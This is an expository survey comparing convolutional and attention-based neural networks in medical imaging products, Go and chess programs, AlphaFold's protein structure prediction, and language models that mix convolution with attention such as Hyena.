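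Harsy and colleagues report that regulators have approved over 1,400 medical AI algorithms, more than three-quarters of them for radiology. There seems to be no public count of these products by architecture, and manufacturers often disclose little. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* examined 14 healthcare products, mostly for medical images, and found a summary of the method for only seven. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* checked whether the US regulator's summaries stated an AI approach at all.

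The indirect evidence points to convolution in approved products. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans taken at the patient's side. Eighteen used deep learning alone, and every architecture the review names is convolutional, including three U-Nets or similar networks. But only five of the 20 studies reported regulatory approval, so the group is a poor sample of approved products. Research models are more varied. In *OpenRad*, a catalogue of openly available radiology models, variants of convolutional networks and transformers are the most common, followed by diffusion models at 12.1%.

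Transpara, a widely tested mammography program from ScreenPoint Medical, is at least partly convolutional. *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021), a briefing from NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and devices, lists its methods as convolutional neural networks, feature classifiers and image analysis algorithms. Sweden's randomised mammography trial, which included 105,915 women, used version 1.7.0 of the program, according to Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. The software sorted the X-rays for reading by one or two radiologists and highlighted suspicious areas. The NICE briefing describes the product in general, but it appeared in the year the trial began, so version 1.7.0 was very likely convolutional too.

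Hall reports that invasive cancers diagnosed between screenings were 16% less common in the group screened with AI than in the group whose scans were read by two radiologists without AI. That comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the convolutional networks, or whether a transformer would have done better.

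## Go and chess programs, from convolution to attention

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It combined convolutional networks with tree search, a year before the transformer appeared. Its successor AlphaZero, also convolutional, beat a leading chess program in 2017, and from 2022 chess programmers began to replace convolution with attention. Board games allow unusually direct comparisons of the two designs, because two networks can play each other thousands of times using the same search program.

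Researchers rate programs on the Elo scale, where a lead of *D* points predicts an average score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points 76% and 600 points 97%. Ratings from different pools of opponents are not comparable.

### AlphaGo's networks and search

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Silver (2016) fed the board to AlphaGo's convolutional layers as a 19 × 19 image. A policy network gave a probability for every possible move, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. The value network learned from the results of self-play games. In the version that beat Lee Sedol, each network had 12 convolutional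 layers with 256 filters.

AlphaGo used these networks to guide a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position *s*, the search follows the move *a* with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

*Q* is the average result of earlier lines through the move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *c* is a constant. With *c* = 1 and 100 tries in total, a move with probability 0.4 that the search has tried 60 times gets a bonus of 0.07, while an untried move with probability 0.05 gets 0.5. The search therefore concentrates on promising moves but still checks some unlikely ones. When a line reaches a new position, the value network rates it and the search updates its averages. AlphaGo also rated positions by playing fast games from them to the end.

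The rules of Go fit convolution closely, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. The rules are the same everywhere on the board, which matches weight sharing. They also depend on liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones, which matches convolution's small windows. Rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value, so every position supplies eight training examples.

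### Where AlphaGo Zero's strength came from

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used one residual convolutional network for both tasks and learned without human games. It played against itself, choosing each move by search. Its network then learned to predict the search's choices and the winner by minimising

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the result of the game (1 or −1), *v* is the network's prediction of it, π is the share of the search's tries that each move received, *p* is the network's move probabilities, and the last term is weight decay. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so each round of training gives the next round a stronger player to learn from. After three days, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's TPU chips against 48.

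In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues separated the effect of the network design from that of the training method. They trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each the same search and five seconds per move. Two had separate policy and value networks, and two had a shared one. Within each pair, one used 12 plain convolutional layers, as in the program that beat Lee Sedol, and the other used 20 residual blocks. A separate tournament between finished programs measures the effects of search and of learning without human games.

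| Comparison | Elo gain |
|---|---|
| Residual blocks instead of plain convolutions | Over 600 |
| One shared network instead of two | About 600 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search instead of its network alone | 2,130 |
| AlphaGo Zero instead of AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 327 |

The 600-point gain from residual blocks includes the effect of depth, since the 20 blocks contain 39 convolutional layers and the network without them had 12. Each 3 × 3 layer passes information one point further, so only the deeper network can carry it across a board 19 points wide. The deeper network was stronger even though it needs about three times as much arithmetic per position and could presumably examine fewer positions in five seconds.

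Sharing one network saves arithmetic, which leaves time for more search. Silver and colleagues thought it mattered more that learning both tasks pushed the network towards features useful for both.

Search made the largest difference. The network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 GPUs. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Even the network's rating without search depended on search, because the network had learned from the moves that search produced.

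The benefit of self-play is harder to put into one number. A network of the same design, trained on human games, predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did (54.3% against 49.0%), yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Master had the same architecture and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept hand-designed inputs and fast playouts, so its 327-point deficit to AlphaGo Zero does not measure the effect of human data alone.

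### AlphaZero and the poorer fit with chess

AlphaZero used the same network design and settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver and colleagues noted that chess suits convolution less well than Go does, because its rules vary with position (a pawn can move two squares only from its starting rank) and a queen can cross the board in one move.

AlphaZero's network was an imperfect match for chess, but with extensive training and a strong search it still beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. During training, 5,000 TPUs generated the self-play games.

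### Leela Chess Zero's move to attention

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, built by volunteers. The project's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that its convolutional networks often missed ideas involving distant squares. In those networks, information about a piece on h8 needs at least seven steps from square to square to reach a1, in the opposite corner. A transformer with one token per square needs only one layer, which takes little compute for 64 tokens.

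According to Leela Chess Zero's *2022 Progress!* (2023), the developers first used attention only in the part of the network that outputs move probabilities, then replaced the whole network with a transformer. The table lists their strongest convolutional network, T78, and four transformers. The ratings are for play without search, relative to T78.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (billions) | Elo |
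|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78, convolutional | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

BT1 matched T78 with less than half the arithmetic. Most of the later gains came from adapting the transformer to chess, especially its position encoding. Encodings for text and images usually weaken the link between tokens as they get further apart, but on a chessboard, a bishop's square is more closely related to the far end of its diagonal than to the square beside it.

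The developers first gave every attention head a learned number for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares and added it to the attention scores. This made a network play as if it were 50% larger. But the best numbers depend on the position, because the two ends of a diagonal are less connected when pawns fill it than when it is open. The next encoding, smolgen, compresses the whole board into a short vector and calculates new numbers for every head from it. It improved play as much as another 50% increase in size would have, and reduced speed by 10%. After training, most heads each followed the moves of one type of piece, though nobody had programmed them to.

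Other parts of the transformer mattered less in chess than elsewhere. Widening the feed-forward networks from one to four times the token's width helped very little, although feed-forward networks had given Domhan's convolutional translator its biggest improvement.

### Strength against compute

Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, trained the same small transformer with three position encodings and measured how often its preferred move matched that of the search-based program that had generated the training games. The match rate was 57.4% with a learned vector for each square, 58.2% with learned numbers for each horizontal and vertical distance, and 59.3% with learned vectors for each pair of squares, added to the queries, keys and values. Doubling the network's size raised the rate by about 1.5 points, slightly less than the gain from replacing the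 first encoding with the third.

With that encoding, a transformer of 6 million parameters had a rating of 2,105 without search, compared with 1,620 for AlphaZero's network, and used an eighth of the arithmetic. But the transformer had learned from games played by a newer and stronger program, so architecture alone doesn't explain the 485-point difference.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), DeepMind trained a transformer of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Without a tree search, it rates the result of every legal move and plays the best one. It reached an Elo of 2,895 in fast games on the website Lichess, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The DeepMind researchers claimed grandmaster-level play only against people on that site, and acknowledged that Leela's networks were stronger when neither used search.

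In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison of the two designs in chess. They compared a 195-million-parameter convolutional network that Leela had used in tournaments with a 191-million-parameter transformer whose encoding works like smolgen. Each network played in two ways, choosing its highest-rated move directly or rating the position after every legal move. They put the average number of legal moves at 20.

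| Network | Method | Operations per move (billions) | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Direct | 12.5 | 2,096 | 82.1% |
| Transformer | Direct | 7.6 | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| Convolutional | Every legal move | 249 | 2,168 | 92.5% |
| Transformer | Every legal move | 152 | 2,466 | 97.2% |
| DeepMind's transformer | Every legal move | 427 | 2,299 | 94.2% |

The transformer led the convolutional network by nearly 300 points with about 40% less arithmetic. It also beat DeepMind's transformer, and it used a fifty-sixth of the arithmetic per move, mostly because it needed only one evaluation. DeepMind's network received the board as a line of 77 tokens, with an encoding that treated opposite corners as the most distant squares even though they share a diagonal, so attention alone doesn't explain the result. In a separate test on small transformers, the smolgen-like encoding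 scored 83 points higher than a learned vector per square.

Inside the full Leela program, with search, the transformer's lead shrank to between 105 and 112 Elo points in 2,000 games at each of three speeds. Both programs had equal time, so the transformer benefited from needing less arithmetic as well as from its better judgement. Strong chess programs draw many games, which compresses Elo differences, and search probably corrects some of a weaker network's mistakes. The lead hardly changed as thinking time quadrupled, although each side had only about half a minute even in the slowest games.

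Monroe and colleagues did not retrain the convolutional network on the transformer's training games, which came from a 2024 version of Leela, so some of the 100 points may come from newer data. In early experiments, they found that it made almost no difference whether a convolutional network or a transformer had generated the games, but they thought the strength of the program that played them mattered a great deal.

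Versions of Leela that use transformers have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments, but Stockfish still had the higher general rating in April 2026, at 3,652 to Leela's 3,444. Stockfish combines a very fast search with a small neural network that is neither convolutional nor a transformer.

### Attention in Go

Go programs adopted attention later. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) introduced ResTNet, a hybrid that alternates residual convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. ResTNet raised the win rate on the full-size board from 53.6% to 60.9% and improved the recognition of ladders from 59% to 80%. Ladders are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. They are among the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training.

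*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) still uses AlphaGo Zero's convolutional network, without its normalisation layers. But KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, gained a transformer design in 2026. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its notice *Transformers are here* that the new network gives significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, though the notice contains no ratings.

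### The cyclic-group weakness

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an attack that exploits a weakness in KataGo's convolutional networks. The attacker lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program, which loses to amateur players, won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. It could win even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

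The same attack worked on five other strong Go programs. All five probably used convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style self-play, though two are closed-source. KataGo's developer suspected that convolution was the cause. To judge whether a large ring can survive, a network has to combine information from all the way around it, and a convolutional network might instead learn a local rule that fails on large groups.

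In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues kept self-play training but replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer Vision Transformer, which they trained for 563 GPU-days entirely on its own games. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker with the same computing budget. It still reached roughly the level of top human players when it examined 32,768 positions per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

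After further training against the transformer, the attacker still won 78% of games, even when the transformer examined 65,536 positions per move. The original attacker, trained only against a convolutional network, won 2.5% of games against a version of the transformer that searched less. Those few wins suggest that the two designs had learned a similar mistake. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 × 11, where distance is less of an obstacle.

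The failure therefore does not require convolution, although every program known to fail had seemed to use it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, and neither side learns to punish the mistake. This explanation remains untested, since they did not change the training method while keeping convolution. They also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would avoid the weakness.

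Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. In the ResTNet experiments, adding attention lowered the attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. But the researchers measured this on the attacker's existing games and did not train a new attacker against ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues showed that further training can matter. A convolutional KataGo trained on examples of the attack never lost to the original attacker, but after the attacker trained further, it won 92% of its games.

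## AlphaFold, from a convolutional to an attention-based network

The version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold that won the 2018 contest in predicting protein shapes was a convolutional network. Its successor, usually called AlphaFold 2, relied on attention and won by a much larger margin in 2020. Between the two contests, DeepMind changed far more than the layers, so the improvement can't be credited to attention alone. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

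### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and this shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory takes months to years. By 2021, researchers had measured the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

Evolution provides the main clue for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Related proteins usually fold similarly even where their sequences differ. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other. Prediction programs therefore line up related sequences in a table called an alignment, with one sequence per row and one residue position per column, and look for columns that change together.

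Every two years since 1994, the CASP contest has tested programs that predict protein shapes. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or are measuring, but have not published. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, accuracy improved slowly until 2016, and the programs still could not accurately predict the shapes of difficult proteins.

The contest's main score, the global distance test (GDT), lays the predicted shape over the measured one and counts the residues that are close to their true positions:

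$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_r$ is the percentage of residues within *r* ångströms (Å) of their correct positions. One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. If 50% of residues are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the score is 77.5.

### The convolutional system of 2018

*Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans et al., 2020) describes a network that treats a protein of *L* residues as an *L* × *L* image. Pixel (*i*, *j*) holds the features of residues *i* and *j*, along with 484 numbers that measure how their two columns in the alignment vary together. The network has 220 residual blocks, each with a 3 × 3 dilated convolution, with dilations that cycle through 1, 2, 4 and 8. For every pair of residues, it outputs a probability for each of 64 distance ranges between 2 and 22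 Å.

A separate program then turned the distances into a shape. It described the chain by two angles per residue, φ and ψ, and adjusted them by gradient descent to minimise a cost whose main term is

$$V(\phi, \psi) = -\sum_{i,j} \log P\left(d_{ij}(\phi, \psi)\right)$$

where $d_{ij}(\phi, \psi)$ is the distance between the two residues in the trial shape and *P* is the network's probability for that distance. A trial shape has a low cost if most of its distances are ones that the network considers likely. Smaller terms keep the angles plausible and stop atoms from overlapping. The program repeated the search up to 5,000 times per protein.

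Senior and colleagues tested the terms on 377 protein domains, which are parts of proteins that fold independently. Removing the distance term cut the average TM-score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the predicted overall shape matches the real one, from about 0.64 to 0.27. Removing any one of the other terms barely lowered the score.

In the 2018 contest, AlphaFold reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 domains for which no closely related structure was available. The next best group reached that score on 14. Convolution can't explain that lead, because two other entrants, RaptorX-Contact and DMPfold, also predicted distances with deep residual convolutional networks, according to *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction*. Senior and colleagues credited several factors together, including the network's design, its input features, the way they varied the training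 examples, and their selection of data.

### Residues far apart in the chain

Two residues that touch in the folded protein can be hundreds of places apart in the chain, which is hard for a convolution along the sequence to span. The 2018 network avoided this difficulty by working on a grid of residue pairs, in which even distant residues such as 10 and 300 have a pixel of their own.

Keeping the pixels consistent with one another is harder. Distances obey the triangle inequality, $d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$. If residue 150 is 5 Å from residue 10 and 6 Å from residue 300, then residues 10 and 300 can be at most 11 Å apart. The pixels for these three pairs are far apart in the image. A convolution combines nearby pixels, such as (10, 300) and (11, 301), whose residues are neighbours in the chain but may not be relevant to the triangle.

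One cycle of spacings in the network's dilated convolutions reaches 15 pixels in each direction, and the network has 55 cycles, enough to cross a large part of the image. But to save memory and reduce overfitting, DeepMind always ran it on squares of 64 × 64 pixels. No square that size contains both (10, 300) and (10, 150), so the network could not use the distance between residues 10 and 150 to predict the distance between residues 10 and 300. It still had some information about the rest of the chain, because the 484 numbers for each pair came from a statistical model fitted to the whole alignment.

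### AlphaFold 2, step by step

The 2020 system, described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), keeps two tables throughout most of the network. The alignment table has a vector for every residue of every related sequence, and the pair table has a vector for every pair of residues. The network thus learns directly from the aligned sequences instead of from statistics calculated beforehand. It also receives the measured structures of similar proteins, called templates, when they are available.

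A stack of 48 blocks, named the Evoformer, updates both tables. In the alignment table, attention runs along each row, so that the residues of one sequence exchange information, with weights

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_{ij}\right)$$

The network computes $b_{ij}$ from the pair table. It serves the same purpose as the relative position score $w_{i-j}$ described earlier, but it depends on the information the network has computed about the two residues instead of their distance in the chain. Attention then runs down each column, comparing the related sequences at one position, and a feed-forward network follows.

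Next, the block uses the alignment to update the pair table. For residues *i* and *j*, it multiplies the vectors in columns *i* and *j* and combines the products over all the sequences, which gives the network a learned measure of whether the two columns change together.

The triangle operations then update each pair using every possible third residue. The triangle multiplicative update, leaving out its gates and normalisation, is

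$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \sum_{k} u_{ik} \odot v_{jk}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the pair's vector, *u* and *v* are learned linear functions of the pair table, and ⊙ multiplies vectors number by number. Residue 150 can therefore inform the pair (10, 300) in a single step. Triangle attention does a similar job with attention weights: the pair (*i*, *j*) averages over the pairs (*i*, *k*), and the third side (*j*, *k*) adjusts the weights.

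Triangle attention reduces computation by letting each residue pair attend only to pairs in the same row or column. A protein of 256 residues has 65,536 pairs, and full attention among them would need about 4.3 billion scores per head. Triangle attention needs 16.8 million for each direction. The work still grows with the cube of the protein's length. On one GPU, a prediction took 0.6 minutes for 256 residues and 2.1 hours for 2,500.

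The structure module turns the result into atomic coordinates. It represents each residue as a rigid body with its own position and rotation, and starts with all of them at the same point. Invariant point attention then lets residues exchange information based on their current positions in space, and the module uses that information to move each residue. The calculation is equivariant to rotations of the whole protein.

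The network feeds its output back into its input three times, a process called recycling, so it makes four passes through its 48 blocks. To see how the shape develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the trained network and attached a separate structure module to every block. The network found the final shape of one bacterial protein within the first few blocks, but it kept rearranging a difficult coronavirus protein through nearly all of them.

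Unlike the 2018 system, AlphaFold 2 is trained end to end. The loss measures errors in the final atomic positions, and training adjusts the weights of every earlier stage, including the layers that process the alignment, to reduce those errors.

### The 2020 result and what else had changed

In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 Å and the next best method's was 2.8 Å, ignoring the worst 5% of residues in each prediction. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. The contest ranks groups by summing how many standard deviations each GDT score lies above the average. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 totalled 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1. In 2018, the convolutional AlphaFold led 52.8 to 36.6 in the hardest category. These totals cover different proteins and use somewhat different rules, but the lead clearly grew.

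The two systems differed in at least these ways:

| | AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main layers | 220 dilated convolution blocks | 48 blocks of attention, triangle multiplication and feed-forward networks |
| Evolutionary input | Statistics from the alignment | The aligned sequences |
| Residues per training example | Two fragments of 64 | 256, later 384 |
| Step from pairs to shape | Separate optimisation | Structure module, trained with the rest |
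| Passes through the network | One | Four |
| Training data | 29,427 measured domains | Measured proteins, plus predicted shapes for about 356,000 sequences |
| Training of one network | 8 GPUs, about 5 days | 128 TPUv3 cores, about 11 days |

AlphaFold 2 also searched larger sequence databases, including one that DeepMind helped build, which covers 2.2 billion protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues reran the contest proteins without it, the mean GDT fell by 0.4 points. Without another large database, the mean fell by 0.7, and without both, by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. Accuracy falls sharply when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences and barely improves beyond about 100.

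### Removing parts of AlphaFold 2

Jumper and colleagues also trained versions of the network with parts missing and tested them on the 87 contest domains and 2,261 other proteins. They concluded that many mechanisms contribute to the accuracy. Training on the network's own confident predictions improved accuracy considerably. The network predicted shapes accurately with either triangle attention or triangle multiplication alone, though using both was better. Since triangle multiplication is not attention, combining every pair with every third residue seems to matter more than how the network does it.

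AlQuraishi (2021), who reviewed the AlphaFold2 paper, wrote in the commentary *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that the results for invariant point attention were the most surprising. Removing it had almost no effect as long as recycling remained. AlQuraishi also thought that recycling could be removed with little loss of accuracy if invariant point attention stayed, though Jumper and colleagues describe recycling as a marked improvement. Removing both lowered accuracy considerably, especially for proteins with few known relatives. Each part can evidently refine a rough shape, so removing one at a time understates how much they contribute.

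Hayes and Krishnan (2025), in *Quantifying the Role of OpenFold Components in Protein Structure Prediction*, later switched off individual parts of a trained OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2. They tested it on 154 proteins that it predicted well. Among the attention layers, skipping column attention, which compares related sequences, reduced accuracy the most. With column attention as the only attention in the Evoformer, the median TM-score fell by just 0.089. Skipping the feed-forward networks lowered it far more, by 0.765 for the pair table and 0.829 for the alignment table. Skipping triangle attention hardly affected most proteins, while the effect of skipping triangle multiplication varied widely.

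These numbers show how much one trained network depended on each part. A network trained without a part from the start could learn to compensate, and suddenly removing a part from all 48 blocks disrupts every later layer. Still, the large effect of removing the feed-forward networks indicates that AlphaFold 2 depends on more than its attention layers, as did the models in the translation experiments.

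### Retraining on less data

In *OpenFold* (2024), Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues trained AlphaFold 2's design from scratch and got about the same accuracy as the original. On 90 domains from the 2022 contest, *OpenProteinSet* reports a mean GDT of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2.

They then trained the network on less data. They measured accuracy by lDDT, the share of distances between nearby residues that a prediction gets right, averaged over several tolerances. With the full data, the network peaked at 0.83. With 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the total, it passed 0.81. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that the convolutional AlphaFold achieved in the 2018 contest after training on about 29,000 domains. The last two scores are only roughly comparable because the test proteins differed, and those in the contest were probably harder.

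The network also worked on unfamiliar shapes. Ahdritz and colleagues trained one version almost entirely on proteins made of helices and another almost entirely on proteins made of flat sheets. Both versions scored above 0.7 on proteins that combine helices and sheets.

The Vision Transformer of 2020, by contrast, needed far more images than a convolutional network to do well. Jumper and colleagues attribute AlphaFold 2's efficiency to the physical and geometric assumptions in its design, such as the triangle operations. Alignments also help, since even a network trained on 1,000 proteins receives the related sequences of each one. But the convolutional AlphaFold had alignments too, so they can't account for the whole difference.

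### Simpler designs since 2021

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and other partners. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) cut the alignment processing from 48 blocks to four and replaced its attention with an average that takes less computation and gets its weights from the pair table. The 48 main blocks keep the triangle operations but no longer hold the alignment. A diffusion module, which starts from random atomic positions and has no built-in equivariance, replaces the structure module.

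AlphaFold 3, which has no column attention, was more accurate on single proteins than its predecessor, AlphaFold-Multimer. A redesigned network could therefore do without column attention, although the trained AlphaFold 2 depended on it heavily. AlphaFold 3 has about as much difficulty as its predecessor with proteins that have few known relatives.

*SimpleFold*, developed at Apple (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), removes the alignment, the pair table and the triangle operations and uses ordinary transformer blocks. Training mixes the true atomic positions $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$, giving $x_t = t x + (1-t)\varepsilon$, and the network learns to predict the direction $x - \varepsilon$ from the noise to the protein. It is trained on randomly rotated proteins instead of having equivariance built in. It gets evolutionary information from ESM2, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that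 other researchers had trained on protein sequences.

Wang and colleagues compared it with earlier systems on 70 proteins from the 2020 contest and 183 generally easier ones from the CAMEO22 collection. The table gives mean GDT scores out of 100.

| System | Evolutionary information | Triangle operations | 2020 contest | CAMEO22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | Yes | 78.3 | 84.4 |
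| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 62.2 | 82.6 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | Protein language model | No | 63.9 | 80.2 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | Protein language model | No | 51.3 | 74.6 |

SimpleFold trails AlphaFold 2 by 14 points on the contest proteins, but only AlphaFold 2 uses an alignment. ESMFold is a closer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it replaces the alignment with a language model, but it keeps the pair table and triangle operations. SimpleFold is 1.7 points ahead of ESMFold on the contest proteins and 2.4 behind on CAMEO22, though ESMFold's median is slightly higher on both. A large plain transformer can thus roughly match a specialised design when neither uses alignments, and much of AlphaFold 2's lead may come from its alignments.

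SimpleFold also learned from the specialised designs. Only about 2% of its largest training set consists of measured structures, and nearly all the rest are predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, which use triangle operations. As with the ConvNeXts that learned from DINOv3, its scores don't show that it could have learned as much without such teachers.

Models of different designs have trouble with proteins that switch between two quite different folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a retrained AlphaFold 2 that correctly predicted 57% of unseen alternative shapes but consistently failed on large changes. A diffusion model and a protein language model had similar trouble.

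None of these studies replaced AlphaFold 2's attention with convolutions while keeping its alignment input, structure module, recycling and training data the same, the kind of controlled swap Domhan made for translation. It is fair to credit attention with letting AlphaFold 2 learn directly from whole alignments and connect distant residues in one step, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the only way to do either. No one has measured how many of the points gained between 2018 and 2020 came from attention alone.

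## Language and genome models that combine convolution with attention

Several recent language and genome models contain both convolution and attention layers. Their designers mostly use convolution to pass information between neighbouring tokens, or across inputs so long that attention would take too much compute. They use attention to find a particular earlier item by its content.

### Recall from context

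Associative recall is the ability to predict the next token by recalling what followed the current token earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read "A 1 B 7 C 3 B" should predict 7, because 7 followed B the first time. Ordinary text contains many such cases. Once an article has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" is a good guess after the next "Tim".

Attention does it in two steps. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the vector for the first B contains nothing about the 7 after it. One attention layer therefore copies information about each token into the next token's vector, and the vector for 7 then records that it follows a B. In a later layer, the query of the final B matches the key of that 7, and attention copies the 7 into the final B's vector, whether the 7 is 3 or 3,000 places back.

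A convolution weights tokens by their distance instead. In the example, the answer is three places before the end, but it would be five places back if the sequence ended in A and one place back if it ended in C. No fixed set of weights picks out the right token in all three cases. A convolution can bring all the digits forward and leave the choice to later steps, but then its vectors have to hold more candidates as the text gets longer.

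### Hyena and long convolutions

To avoid attention's quadratic cost on long texts, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, replaced attention with convolutions whose filters are as long as the input. Between the convolutions they put gates, which multiply two vectors number by number. Their layer, called Hyena, computes

$$z^{1} = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_t = x^n_t\,(h^n * z^n)_t \quad \text{for } n = 1, \dots, N$$

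where *v* and the $x^n$ are learned linear functions of the input, $h^n$ is a filter, and ∗ is a convolution over position *t* and everything before it. The final *z* is the output. The filters stay fixed after training, but the gates depend on the input, so the layer as a whole responds to content. The language models used two or three of these steps per layer.

An ordinary filter that spans 65,536 tokens would need 65,536 weights for each number in a token's vector. Hyena instead uses a small neural network that takes a distance and outputs the filter's weight at that distance, so the number of parameters doesn't grow with the length of the text.

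Applying such a filter directly to *n* tokens takes about *n*²/2 multiplications, because every position draws on every earlier one. With the fast Fourier transform, the work grows roughly as *n* log *n*. The transform rewrites the filter and the input as sums of waves of different frequencies. Convolution then only requires multiplying the two numbers at each frequency, and a reverse transform turns the products back into a sequence. For 65,536 tokens, *n*²/2 is about 2.1 billion and *n* log₂ *n* is about 1 million, ignoring constant factors.

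The actual speed-up is smaller because Fourier transforms use graphics chips less efficiently than attention does. In timing tests by Poli and colleagues, Hyena overtook a standard attention program at 2,048 tokens and the faster FlashAttention between 4,096 and about 8,000. At 64,000 tokens it was 100 times as fast.

On the Pile, a large collection of English text, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2 and a GPT-style transformer 9.1. Both models had 355 million parameters and were trained on 15 billion tokens, but Hyena used 18% fewer operations. On an artificial recall test with 30 different symbols and a sequence of 64,000 tokens, a two-layer Hyena scored 100% and a two-layer transformer 27%. Hyena therefore seemed to have solved the problem that fixed filters face.

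### A harder recall test

Later in 2023, a team that included two of Hyena's designers trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, using the same software for all of them (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, *Zoology*). Their transformer, which had newer refinements than the one in the Hyena comparison, beat every gated convolutional model of similar size.

To find where the gap came from, they picked out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, leaving out pairs common enough in the training data for a model to have memorised them. These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between the gated convolutional models and the transformers. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a Hyena model 20 times its size.

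Earlier recall tests were too easy to reveal the problem. Each sequence had one question, always at the end, and used fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues designed a version with several questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They trained two-layer networks of various widths on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated convolutional networks passed 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length, so a sequence of 512 tokens needed vectors of at least 512 numbers.

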